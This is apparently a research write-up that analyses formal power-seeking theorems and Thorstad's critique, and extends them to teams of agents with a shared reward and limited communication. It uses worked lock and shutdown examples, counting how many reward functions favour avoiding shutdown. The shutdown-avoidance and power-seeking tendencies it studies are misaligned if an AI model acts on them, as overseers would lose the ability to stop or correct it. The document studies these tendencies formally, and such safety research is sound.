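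Randomness can also prevent one branch from containing any copy of another. A permutation changes which outcome gets which probability but not the probabilities themselves. It can turn a guaranteed cherry into a guaranteed apple but not into a gamble between the two, so a branch that offers only gambles contains no copy of a branch that offers a guaranteed outcome.

Turner and Tadepalli also state the counting theorem without assuming an optimizer, so it covers some suboptimal decision procedures. They call a procedure retargetable from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{B}$ if permuting its objective, or another parameter that controls it, turns every choice of $\mathcal{A}$ into a choice of $\mathcal{B}$. If $n$ such permutations always produce valid and distinct parameters, the $n$-to-1 majority follows. A procedure that moves Pac-Man towards the ghost whatever its parameter isn't retargetable.

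### What the reward attaches to

Whether there is a majority, and how large it is, depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent presses one of four keys at each of ten steps, and a screen shows the last key pressed. If the agent presses key 1 first, the screen goes dark and stays dark whatever it presses later. We can compare pressing key 1 first with pressing key 2 first.

| What the reward depends on | Outcomes after key 1 | Outcomes after key 2 | Majority for key 2 over key 1 |
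|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of observations | 1 | $4^9 = 262{,}144$ | At least 262,144 to 1 |
| The final screen only | 1 | 4 | At least 4 to 1 |
| The whole sequence of actions and observations | 262,144 | 262,144 | None |

When the reward depends on observation sequences, the agent loses almost all its options by switching off the screen. It loses far fewer when the reward depends only on the final screen, because many sequences end with the same screen. Rewarding only the final screen is similar to rewarding terminal states in an MDP.

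In the third case, the agent can still press keys in front of a dark screen, and the reward function can distinguish every sequence of presses. The two branches have the same number of outcomes, and because the environment is deterministic, the agent can bring about each one with certainty. A permutation can swap all the outcomes of one branch with those of the other. It turns every reward function that favours key 1 into one that favours key 2, and vice versa, so each orbit contains as many reward functions that favour key 1 as favour key 2.

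Rewarding immediate actions can reverse the conclusion about survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider a five-action version of the game Montezuma's Revenge and suppose that every first action except "down" kills the player. If the reward depends on the first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the fatal actions as favour "down". If it depends on later outcomes, most reward functions favour survival and therefore "down".

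### Whether the count says anything about trained agents

An orbit count gives each permutation equal weight, but a designer doesn't choose a reward function at random from an orbit. Turner and colleagues recognize this. They argue that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking, and that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't favour harmful power-seeking.

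Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that that difficulty has to be argued for, not assumed. An agent with a given reward function maximizes that function, so what it would do with a permuted one doesn't affect its behaviour. The permutations matter only if designers or training environments could easily have produced them. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would make one of the other actions better than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent not to help her.

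The count becomes a probability if we assume complete ignorance about the agent's goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* models this ignorance by treating all permutations of a utility function as equally likely. If one branch contains a copy of another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. But the paper does not claim that actual AI systems will have anything like random goals.

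Weighting reward functions by simplicity doesn't preserve the majority automatically. Suppose a function that takes $\ell$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-\ell}$. In the example with the keys, each reward function on observation sequences that favours a dark screen has $2^{18}$ permuted versions that favour key 2. Specifying one of these takes about 18 extra bits, plus a fixed number $c$ to describe the swap. Their combined weight, relative to the original, is then about

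$$2^{18} \cdot 2^{-(18+c)} = 2^{-c},$$

so the extra description length cancels the advantage in numbers. Some permuted versions may have shorter descriptions, but the counting theorem gives no reason to expect this.

A trained system's goals also need not match its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward afterwards. They speculate that different rewards would still instil different goals, and that capable agents would therefore be retargetable through their rewards. Thorstad objects that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument. Turner has become sceptical of this use of the theorems. In 2023 he judged that his 2021 argument for the general form was right in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because reward functions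 aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal.

### Whether the choice of states decides the result

Thorstad also reverses the conclusion about shutdown by changing the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland has 100 states and an agent that maximizes average reward can stay in any of them, Dreamland beats the two corners of the right room by at least 50 to 1 in every orbit.

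He argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They might say that a sophisticated agent would regard all these ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and it was no better when shutdown was a single state. Or they might accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could avert the threat by telling their agents about Dreamland.

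One reply is that analysts can't choose the number of states freely, because the agent's design determines which situations its reward function can distinguish, and the world determines which of those the agent can reach. If an agent can't tell apart a billion variants of Pac-Man's "game over" screen, an analyst who counts them as separate states describes the game incorrectly. This makes the theorems testable for a particular design, but it doesn't show that training is as likely to attach a high value to one distinguishable state as to any other.

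"Most reward functions" means most of those that a particular description of the environment allows, and the same environment can have several accurate descriptions. For example, each state could include a log of every action the agent has chosen, with the log continuing after shutdown. Adding the log changes nothing else in the environment, but the tendency to favour staying on can disappear, as it does for action-observation sequences. Most of the original reward functions, which don't depend on the log, still favour staying on. But they are now a small part of a much larger set in which most functions depend on the log.

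*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an argument for survival that doesn't use permutations. With some idealization, a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the same lottery as if someone had destroyed it. Its feasible set then includes everything available to it after destruction, so survival is at least as good for every utility function, not just for most. This works only if the agent's survival isn't part of the outcome. In the MDP theorems it is, because shutdown is one of the states that can carry a reward.

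### Options that power does not rank

Even a complete ignorance of goals often yields no prediction. In a case from *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent can take one of two paths. On the first it rules out one outcome, and the rest become equally likely. On the second it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the best expected utilities are:

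| Utilities | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Every member of the first orbit favours ruling out an outcome, because an agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst one. Every member of the second favours making an outcome more likely, because an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best one. Predicting which path an agent will take therefore requires knowing which kind of agent it is.

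The theorems also prove less about harm than the papers' titles might suggest. Thorstad distinguishes between keeping options open and pursuing so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Showing that an agent has some reason to preserve its options doesn't show how much it would sacrifice to do so. Most people sometimes pursue money, for example, but few would rob a bank to get it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimizers would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. POWER measures what one agent can achieve, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking it would disempower others.

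## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold for joint policies

Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold beyond fully observable MDPs, but left partially observable environments to future work. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an early post in the same line of research, lists full observability among its assumptions. A reply in the comments confirms that the analysis does not cover several agents acting in one environment.

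A limited search found no published theorem on power-seeking in Dec-POMDPs, though a more thorough search might. It returned only work on single agents, such as Thorstad's critique and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The arguments below that extend the single-agent theorems to teams are therefore new, except where a source is named.

### Why the occupancy-state MDP is the wrong place to start

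The 2021 theorems require an MDP with a finite number of states and the freedom to permute rewards among those states. The optimal solutions of the occupancy-state MDP are the team optima, but being an MDP is not enough for the theorems to apply to it.

An occupancy state is a probability distribution, so there are infinitely many. Bernstein and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a single agent in a POMDP, whose beliefs form a continuous space that standard MDP techniques can't handle directly. Turner and Tadepalli don't assume a finite environment in their most general counting theorem, but they write that they don't see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. With a finite horizon, a team that starts from a given $b_0$ and has finitely many deterministic rules at each stage can reach only finitely many occupancy states, so the others can be ignored.

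The rewards are a more serious problem. A team's reward function assigns values to underlying states and actions, and the value of an occupancy state is a weighted average of these. Suppose a team can end in one of three occupancy states, which are target A for certain, target B for certain, and an even mixture of the two. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the mixture is worth 5. The values 10, 0 and 5 can be assigned to the three occupancy states in six ways, but only the two that give the mixture 5 correspond to any reward on the targets. If a theorem counted all six, the mixture would be the best option in two of them, although it can never be better than both targets.

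The lock shows how such a count could mislead. Running can lead to 30 final occupancy states, one for each entry, whereas halting leads to one. If we could permute rewards freely among these 31 states, running would be favored over halting by 30 to 1. But with a real reward function, the value of an entry depends only on its target, not on the digit. The 30 states therefore have at most three different values, all depending mainly on how good or bad it is to jam the lock.

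The reduction can still be exact. Kori and Watanabe illustrate this for single agents with a small POMDP whose maximal total expected reward is 2, both in its original form and as an MDP over beliefs. The occupancy-state MDP likewise preserves the optimal value for every reward function the team might have. But the 2021 theorems also require every permuted reward on the occupancy states to come from some reward function on the original states.

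### Joint policies as outcome lotteries

The difficulty disappears if we permute the values of outcomes instead. Let the outcomes be the possible final states, and let $u$ give each a value. Every joint policy $\pi$ brings about some outcome lottery $x^\pi$, and its expected return is

$$V(\pi) = u \cdot x^\pi$$

This is linear in the lottery, as Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires. Both *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) and Peralez and colleagues prove the closely related fact that a fixed joint policy's value is linear in the occupancy state.

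The team's feasible set is

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x^\pi : \pi \text{ is a joint policy the members can carry out}\}$$

The set of lotteries the team can choose from depends on the transitions, the observations, the starting distribution and the horizon, but not on $u$, so permuting the utilities doesn't change it. This requires that the members don't observe the reward as they act, as in Oliehoek and Amato's version of the model. If they did, permuting the reward could change what they learn about the hidden state, and the feasible set would then change too.

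The 2022 theorem applies to sets of lotteries, regardless of the number of agents or how a policy produces its lottery. We can therefore let $\mathcal{A}$ contain the lotteries of all joint policies in which agent 1 halts, and $\mathcal{B}$ those of all joint policies in which it runs. If $\mathcal{B}$ contains $n$ copies of $\mathcal{A}$, and each swap involved maps $\mathcal{C}$ onto itself, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many shared utility functions favour running as favour halting.

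The condition on $\mathcal{C}$ matters when there are branches besides these two. If there are only two, one can compare the best lottery in $\mathcal{A}$ directly with the best in $\mathcal{B}$, and Turner and Tadepalli's supporting lemmas give the same majority from the copies alone.

### Two agents with one bit each

Suppose agent 1 first decides whether the team halts or runs. If the team runs, each agent sets one bit without seeing the other's bit. The final state is then 00, 01, 10 or 11, with agent 1's bit first.

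A joint policy consists of a first move for agent 1 and a bit for each agent, so there are eight. The four in which agent 1 halts all lead to the same outcome, and the other four each lead to a different string. The feasible set therefore contains five lotteries, each of which makes one outcome certain.

If the outcomes have five different utilities, there are $5! = 120$ ways to assign them. Halting is best only when "halted" gets the highest value, which happens in $4! = 24$ cases. Running is best in the other 96, four times as many.

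The theorem gives the same result. Swapping "halted" with any of the four strings leaves the other strings unchanged and maps the feasible set onto itself, so the running branch contains four copies of the halting branch, and $n = 4$.

For example, if "halted" is worth 10 and the four strings are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, the team halts. If we swap the utilities of "halted" and 01, the team does best if agent 1 runs and sets 0 while agent 2 sets 1. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because both know the plan in advance and the environment is deterministic. A single controller with both agents' information would also run in exactly 96 cases.

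However, both members must be able to adapt to the permuted utilities. If agent 2 set 0 regardless of the reward, the team could reach only "halted", 00 and 10, and running would be better than halting in 80 of the 120 cases.

### An earlier extension to a POMDP

The nearest precedent is an informal note that works through a single-agent example. Its POMDP has nine states (six of them terminal), two actions and one possible observation. The note converts this POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, each a list of nine probabilities, one for each original state. Transitions between beliefs are deterministic because the agent always receives the same observation.

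The note permutes rewards among the nine original states. Permuting them among the beliefs would run into the same problem as permuting them among occupancy states. The agent's objective is still a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so the agent's choice depends only on expected utilities, and a power-seeking tendency follows from a draft of the 2022 theorem.

This already covers teams whose members never receive an informative observation. For such a team, a joint policy is just a sequence of joint actions and the occupancy state reduces to a distribution over states, so the team behaves like the note's agent. Covering other teams requires allowing for private observations. The feasible set does this by including only lotteries over joint policies that the members can carry out.

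### The assumptions one by one

| Assumption for a single agent | For a team with a shared reward |
|---|---|
| One decision-maker with one objective | Holds for the choice of a joint policy |
| Finitely many states and options | Holds with a finite horizon; needs restating for an endless run |
| The agent sees the state | Fails, but the 2022 theorem doesn't need it |
| The agent chooses optimally | Holds only if the team reaches the team optimum |
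| One branch contains a copy of the other | Needs restating to include the members' observations |
| Options that are never best can be ignored | Holds, if one judges them by what the team can do |
| Reward depends only on states | Needs restating if actions or messages carry rewards |
| Every state has a POWER | Needs restating, since the team may not know the state |

The finiteness assumption holds when the horizon and the sets of actions and observations are finite, because there are then finitely many deterministic joint policies and hence finitely many lotteries. Over an infinite horizon, a single agent in an MDP can still limit itself to the finitely many rules that map states to actions, but a team member may need to base its actions on ever longer histories, so the team has infinitely many joint policies to consider.

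The counting proof requires finitely many outcomes and a best lottery in each branch. If the team discounts future rewards, we can use the states as outcomes and replace each lottery with the discounted share of time the team spends in each state. A best joint policy still exists, because two policies that agree for long enough at the start produce almost the same discounted shares. The theorem therefore still holds, although there may be no algorithm that finds that policy exactly. This argument doesn't work for average reward, the criterion in Turner and colleagues' main theorem, because no finite stretch at the start of a run affects the average.

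**Observability.** In the 2021 theorems, the agent can choose any rule that maps states to actions, but most teams can't carry out all of these rules. The 2022 theorem allows any feasible set, so the team's restrictions don't invalidate it. But they may remove lotteries that the count relies on, in which case the theorem's conditions have to be checked again.

**Optimal choice.** The theorem predicts what a planner would choose if it found the best joint policy. Turner and Tadepalli also cover planners that accept any sufficiently good lottery, or choose better lotteries with higher probability. In all these cases the planner compares lotteries for the whole team.

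A planner that picks among joint policies may behave differently from one that picks among lotteries. In the two-bit example, a planner that chose a lottery at random would halt one time in five. One that chose a joint policy at random would halt half the time, because four of the eight joint policies halt. Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish, for a single agent, turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination.

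Members that choose separately may also fail to agree when two joint policies are equally good. If 00 and 11 are both worth 10 and the other outcomes are worth 0, agent 1 may aim for 00 and agent 2 for 11, and they end up with 01. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes this problem in learning. When a Dec-POMDP is symmetric, training may settle on either a policy or its relabelled version, so agents from different training runs may be incompatible. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method called other-play, which discourages such arbitrary conventions by randomly and independently relabelling each agent's policy during training. The power-seeking theorem instead applies one swap to the whole joint policy, so its members always match.

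### The symmetry must include the observations

For a single agent that sees the state, one branch contains a copy of another if the same sequences of states are possible in both, up to a relabelling. In a team, each member must also be able to carry out its part of the relabelled plan.

Research on Dec-POMDPs already has a definition of symmetry that one can adapt. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, a symmetry relabels the states, actions and observations without changing the transitions or the reward. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* states explicitly that each agent's observation function must stay the same too. For the power-seeking theorem we have to drop the condition on the reward, since an orbit consists of different rewards in one environment. Let $\phi$ relabel the states and, separately for each member, its actions and observations. The remaining conditions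 are

$$T(\phi s' \mid \phi s, \phi a) = T(s' \mid s,a), \qquad O(\phi o \mid \phi a, \phi s') = O(o \mid a, s'), \qquad b_0(\phi s) = b_0(s)$$

Given a joint policy $\pi$, we can define a new one in which member $i$ plays $\phi a_i$ after the history $\phi\bar o_i$ whenever $\pi$ has it play $a_i$ after $\bar o_i$. Each member still uses only its own observations, so the team can carry out the new policy. Relabelling a run under $\pi$ gives a run with the same probability under the new policy, so the new policy's lottery is $\phi x^\pi$. Hence $\phi$ maps the feasible set onto itself.

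The relabelling has to treat each agent's observations separately. If the new label for agent 1's observation depended on what agent 2 saw, agent 1 would need agent 2's information to carry out its part of the joint policy.

*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes a symmetry of this kind in a small game. The environment picks a cat or a dog with equal probability, and only agent 1 sees which, but one of its actions reveals the pet to agent 2. Swapping the two pets is a symmetry only if the swap applies to the states, agent 1's observations and what agent 2 sees after the reveal. If the action revealed only cats, the pets would no longer be interchangeable for the team, even if the states still changed in the same way for both.

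The same thing can happen with two branches. Suppose agent 1 chooses between a left lock and a right lock instead of between running and halting. Each lock has a random one-digit code, three targets and its own jammed state, and agent 2 enters the target and the digit. The two locks have identical transitions, but both agents see the left lock's digit, while only agent 1 sees the right lock's.

For a pooled-information controller, the two locks offer the same options. Swapping them maps the controller's feasible set onto itself, so every orbit splits evenly between left and right. The team, however, can reach any target on the left with certainty and its chosen target on the right with probability only 1/10. The swap would turn a guaranteed left-hand target into a guaranteed right-hand one, which the team can't achieve.

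The swap still works in the other direction. Agent 2 can ignore the digit on the left and enter a fixed one, so the left branch contains a copy of every lottery on the right. In every orbit, at least as many rewards favour the left-hand lock as the right-hand one, and in some orbits strictly more do. The eight rewards that make one outcome worth 1 and all the others worth 0 split evenly, because the team goes to whichever side has the valuable outcome. This holds even when that outcome is a jammed state, although the team can jam the left-hand lock for certain, by entering a wrong digit on purpose, and the right-hand one only nine times in ten. If two outcomes, one target on each side, are worth 1, the team always goes left.

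A symmetry of the whole model is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. In the two-bit example, no relabelling of the model exchanges "halted" with 00, because agent 1 can halt alone but 00 depends on both agents. The theorem still applies because the team can make either outcome certain. Symmetries of the model are useful mainly when the feasible set is too large to list.

A shared reward doesn't make the members of a team interchangeable. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and both receive agent 1's choice as their reward. Swapping the agents changes whose policy determines the reward. A shared reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a branch controlled by agent 2 contains a copy of a branch controlled by agent 1.

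### Lotteries that are never the best choice

Turner and colleagues leave out options that are never uniquely best, which helps because such options may have no copy in the other branch.

Suppose halting in the two-bit example led to a choice between two final states, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a button that picks one of them at random. If the agents don't randomize, the running branch contains no equal gamble between two strings, so it doesn't contain a copy of the whole halting branch. But the button is never better than the better of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so we can leave it out. The running branch contains two copies of what remains, one with 00 and 01 in place of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the other with 10 and 11. At least twice as many utility functions in every orbit therefore favour running as favour halting. In general, we can leave out any lottery that is a mixture of others in the same branch,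 because it never raises the branch's best value.

For a team, those others must be lotteries the team itself can bring about. In the lock, the pooled-information controller can ignore the gamble of entering target A with a fixed digit, because it can reach A for certain or jam the lock for certain. The team can do neither, and if A is worth 1 and everything else 0, the gamble is the team's best option. Removing the lotteries that are never best for the controller would remove every lottery the team can get by running.

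Randomized policies raise a similar issue. If both agents in the two-bit example flip their own coins, each string has probability 1/4. Swapping "halted" with 00 turns this into an equal chance of "halted", 01, 10 and 11. The team can't produce that lottery, because if separate coins can lead to both 01 and 10, they can also lead to 00. So the swap no longer maps the feasible set onto itself. With a shared coin, the team could produce every mixture of the five outcomes, and the symmetry would hold again. This doesn't affect a team that optimizes, since some deterministic joint policy is always at least as good as any randomized one, but it may affect a planner that sometimes chooses inferior lotteries.

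### Rewards for actions and messages

The standard reward $R(s,a)$ depends on the joint action as well as the state. The expected return is still linear, but in the expected number of times each combination of state and joint action occurs:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, m^\pi(s,a), \qquad m^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The theorem therefore applies if we treat these combinations as the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results hold for any vectors, not just probability distributions.

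However, the majority may disappear, as it did for the agent pressing keys in front of a dark screen. Suppose the agents in the two-bit example can still press their buttons after halting, but the presses no longer have any effect. If the reward can depend on the presses, there are four combinations after halting and four after running, so every orbit splits evenly.

One could also store the latest joint action in the state and let the reward depend only on states. This is harmless for a single agent, since it already knows its own actions. In a team, the members must not observe the stored action, or they could use it to communicate.

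Message costs usually work differently. A designer who charges the team a fixed price for each message doesn't intend that price to move to some other outcome when the utilities are permuted. If $c$ is the price and $k^\pi$ is the expected number of messages, the return is

$$V(\pi) = u \cdot x^\pi - c\,k^\pi$$

and only $u$ varies within an orbit. The counting proof still works if every lottery and its copy come with the same expected number of messages, because the costs then cancel. Otherwise, the result depends on the price.

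Suppose agent 1 must send one message to run but none to halt. Let the five utilities be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Price of the message | Cases out of 120 in which running is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 96 |
| 1.5 | 72 |
| 2.5 | 48 |
| 3.5 | 24 |
| 4.5 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1.5 for running, for instance, the team halts if "halted" is worth 4 or 3, because running yields at most $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$. A penalty larger than the gap between the highest and lowest utilities makes halting best in every case. In this example, only the ranking of the five outcomes matters when there is no penalty. Adding one makes the sizes of the gaps between them matter too, so no fixed penalty preserves the 4-to-1 majority in every orbit.

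### POWER when the team does not know the state

POWER is defined for a state, but a team may be unable to do as well from that state as an agent that knows which state it is in. How well the team can do depends on the probabilities of all the states it might be in and on what each member has seen. For a team, POWER therefore has to be defined for an occupancy state, as the team's optimal value from there averaged over the same reward functions.

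For a single agent, one averages the POWER of the states an action may lead to, but this average can be much too high for a team. The lock is an example. Suppose the utilities of the five final states are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Rewards arrive only at the end, so we can use the average optimal value in place of POWER.

| Situation | Average optimal value |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 has halted | 0.5 |
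| Agent 1 has run, and both agents know the code | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 has run, and only agent 1 knows the code | 0.525 |

If both agents knew the code, they could reach any of the three targets or jam the lock on purpose, and the best of four random numbers averages 4/5. Averaging over the ten possible codes would still give 0.8. But the actual team has to use the same entry for every code. Its value is a tenth of the best target, which averages 3/4, plus nine tenths of the jammed state, which averages 1/2:

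$$\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.525$$

For each reward function, the optimal value is convex in the occupancy state, so its average over reward functions is convex too. An uncertain occupancy state therefore never has more POWER than the average POWER of the more definite states it combines.

With this definition, the comparison by orbits still holds, by the same swapping argument. If the lotteries available from one occupancy state contain a copy of those available from another, then in every orbit of reward distributions, at least as many distributions give the first state more POWER as give the second state more.

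## How limited communication changes the share of rewards that favour power

If agent 2 doesn't know the code, running is on average worth only slightly more to the team than halting. This suggests that poor communication might work as a safeguard. A team that can't coordinate well enough to use its options might have less reason to keep them open, so fewer reward functions might favour doing so.

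We can test this claim by assigning a set of utilities to the outcomes in every possible order and counting how often running is the team optimum, first with a channel that lets agent 1 pass on the code and then without one. The counts below are new and unpublished, but they can all be checked by hand. They show that the effect depends on what the team needs the code for.

### Three versions of the lock

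| Version | What needs the code | What a wrong digit does | Final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming lock | Reaching a target after running | Jams the lock | Halted, A, B, C, jammed |
| Resetting lock | Reaching a target after running | Halts the team | Halted, A, B, C |
| Locked stop | Halting | Makes the shutdown fail | Halted, A, B, C, failed |

The jamming lock is the original one. In the locked stop, agent 2 can pick any target freely if agent 1 runs, but must enter a code if agent 1 stops.

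In all three versions, agent 1 chooses between running and stopping before the environment draws the code. If there is a channel, agent 1 can send a message after seeing the code, and agent 2 receives it before acting. This order matches Goldman and Zilberstein's communication model, in which agents act, observe the result and then send messages that arrive instantly.

The order matters because agent 1 could otherwise signal the code through its first move, for example by running only if the code is 4. The team would then have a communication channel even without messages.

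### The jamming lock

Suppose the five outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which gives 120 cases. Let $h$ be the utility of halting, $j$ the utility of jamming the lock, and $m$ the utility of the best target.

With a channel, a team that runs can guarantee any of the four outcomes other than "halted", including the jam. Running is therefore best whenever "halted" doesn't have the highest utility, which is true in 96 cases, as in the two-bit example.

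Without a channel, agent 2 has one chance in ten of entering the right digit. Running is best if

$$\tfrac{1}{10}m + \tfrac{9}{10}j > h$$

If halting is better than jamming, its utility is higher by at least 1. The chance of reaching a target makes running better than a guaranteed jam by at most 0.4, so the team should halt. If jamming is better than halting, the same comparison in reverse shows that the team should run. Running is therefore best exactly when the team prefers jamming the lock to halting, which happens in 60 of the 120 cases.

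Removing the channel reduces the share of cases that favour running from 80% to 50%, as the safeguard claim predicts. Without a channel, running offers only gambles, so it no longer contains the copies of the halting branch that produced the 4-to-1 majority.

### The resetting lock

If a wrong digit simply halts the team, there are four outcomes. With the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are 24 cases. Without a channel, the advantage of running over halting is

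$$\tfrac{1}{10}m + \tfrac{9}{10}h - h = \tfrac{1}{10}(m-h)$$

This is positive in the 18 cases where some target is better than halting. With a channel, the advantage is $m-h$, which is positive in the same cases. In the other six, halting is the best outcome, so a team without a channel should halt. A team with a channel does equally well by halting or by running and entering a wrong digit on purpose.

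Without a channel, the team's best expected utility, averaged over the 24 cases, still falls from 3 to 1.65. But this loss never changes which branch the team prefers, whatever the utilities are, because a failed attempt leaves the team no worse off than if it had halted at the start.

This result holds only if running carries no penalty. If running reduces the reward by 0.15, it is still best in 18 cases with a channel, but only in 12 without one. For example, when the best target is worth 3 and halting is worth 2, a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1 doesn't make up for the penalty.

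### The locked stop

Here the safeguard claim fails. There are again five outcomes and 120 cases, with $f$ for the utility of a failed shutdown.

With a channel, a team that stops can either halt or deliberately make the shutdown fail. A team that runs can reach any of the three targets. Running is best when one of those targets has the highest utility, which happens in 72 cases.

Without a channel, stopping is worth only $\tfrac{1}{10}h + \tfrac{9}{10}f$. The cases are as follows.

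| Outcome with the highest utility | Number of cases | Running is best with a channel | Running is best without a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the targets | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Halted | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| Failed | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | **72** | **90** |

The two counts differ only when "halted" is the best outcome. Suppose halting is worth 4, the best target is worth 3 and a failed shutdown is worth 0. A team with a channel halts and gets 4. A team without one would get 0.4 on average by trying to halt, so it runs and gets 3. A team without a channel tries to halt only if a failed shutdown is the second-best outcome, which is true in six of the 24 cases.

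With poor communication, the share of cases that favour running therefore rises from 60% to 75%. Eighteen of the teams would prefer to halt but can't do so reliably.

### Which branch needs the private information

A channel never lowers the best value that the team can get in either branch. Let $W_{\text{run}}$ and $W_{\text{stop}}$ be the best values without a channel, and let $g_{\text{run}}$ and $g_{\text{stop}}$ be the amounts a channel adds to each. A team with a channel should run if

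$$W_{\text{run}} + g_{\text{run}} > W_{\text{stop}} + g_{\text{stop}}$$

so the channel shifts the comparison towards the branch that gains more from it. In the jamming lock, only running gains. In the locked stop, only stopping does. The resetting lock also makes a channel useful only for running, but the team was already willing to run whenever it could benefit.

Better communication can therefore increase or decrease power-seeking. A safety argument based on poor communication has to show that the members need each other's private information more to keep their options open than to give them up. This may be plausible when halting is a passive default, such as doing nothing, but it is less plausible for a system whose parts must coordinate to shut down safely.

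### Channels that carry only part of the code

A real channel may not have enough capacity to send the whole code. Suppose agent 1 can send one of $k$ messages. The agents can divide the ten digits into $k$ groups beforehand and agree on one digit in each group for agent 2 to enter. Agent 1 then names the group that contains the code, and agent 2 enters the correct digit for $k$ of the ten possible codes.

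In the jamming lock, if $j < h < m$, the team should run when its chance of success is greater than

$$\frac{h-j}{m-j}$$

The same method works for the other two versions. With the same utilities, running is best in the following numbers of cases.

| Possible messages | Chance of entering the right digit | Jamming lock (of 120) | Resetting lock (of 24) | Locked stop (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
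| 1 (no channel) | 10% | 60 | 18 | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 60 | 18 | 90 |
| 4 | 40% | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| 8 | 80% | 96 | 18 | 72 |
| 10 | 100% | 96 | 18 | 72 |

A channel with two possible messages doubles the chance of success without changing any of the counts. With eight messages, the counts are the same as with the full code, although agent 2 still fails 20% of the time. The team's choice under a particular utility function changes only if the chance of success crosses the threshold for that function, so one can't infer the effect on the choice from the amount of information alone.

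### How the gaps between utilities matter

The utilities 0 to 4 are evenly spaced. Other orbits give different counts, because the best choice for a team that is gambling depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The table gives the number of cases, out of 120, in which running is best without a channel. With a channel, the number would be 96 for the jamming lock and 72 for the locked stop in every row.

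| Utilities | Jamming lock, no channel | Locked stop, no channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 31 | 54 | 108 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60 | 90 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 15 | 78 | 84 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 25 | 90 | 78 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 | 96 | 72 |

Losing the channel matters less if one outcome is much better than the rest. When a target is worth 40, even a one-in-ten chance of reaching it is worth at least 4, which is more than the team can get by halting. The team therefore runs, and the count returns to 96. In the locked stop, a team that values halting at 40 tries to halt for the same reason.

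Poor communication therefore does little to restrain which branch a team with one overriding goal chooses, though the team may still do badly on that branch. In the jamming lock, a team that goes for a target worth 40 still fails nine times in ten.

A very bad outcome doesn't have the same effect as a very good one. If the utilities are −100, 1, 2, 3 and 4, running in the jamming lock is best in 60 cases without a channel, the same as with evenly spaced utilities.

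The first row shows that running can be the best choice in fewer than half of the cases. Suppose halting is worth 30, jamming is worth 31 and the best target is worth 20. Running is then worth $0.1 \cdot 20 + 0.9 \cdot 31 = 29.9$, so the team halts even though it would rather jam the lock. It can't be sure of jamming the lock, because the digit it enters may be right. The team also halts if we swap the utilities of halting and jamming. For each of the other nine pairs of utilities for halting and jamming, the cases split evenly between running and halting, so running is best in 54 cases and halting in 66.

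In the jamming lock without a channel, the first row and Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem imply that no single permutation turns every utility function favouring halting into one favouring running. The other rows rule out a permutation that does the reverse, since running is in the majority in most of them. Neither branch has an advantage in every orbit, so predicting the team's choice requires some knowledge of its utilities.

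### A channel as something to acquire

So far, whether the team has a channel has been fixed in advance. But opening a channel may also be one of the team's options, as when two robots can switch on a radio link.

Suppose opening the channel costs nothing and doesn't affect the environment in any other way. The team can then carry out all the joint policies that it could carry out before, because its members can ignore the channel. In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, an agent with nothing to send uses a "null message", which is free. For every shared utility function $u$, the best value with the channel open is therefore at least as high as with it closed:

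$$V^*_{\text{open}}(u) \ge V^*_{\text{closed}}(u)$$

This is stronger than a power-seeking tendency, which allows a minority of reward functions in each orbit to favour the other branch. No permutation of the utilities can make a free channel harmful, and neither can averaging over utility functions. Opening the channel therefore never reduces the team's POWER, whichever distribution of reward functions defines it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses an argument of the same form for survival.

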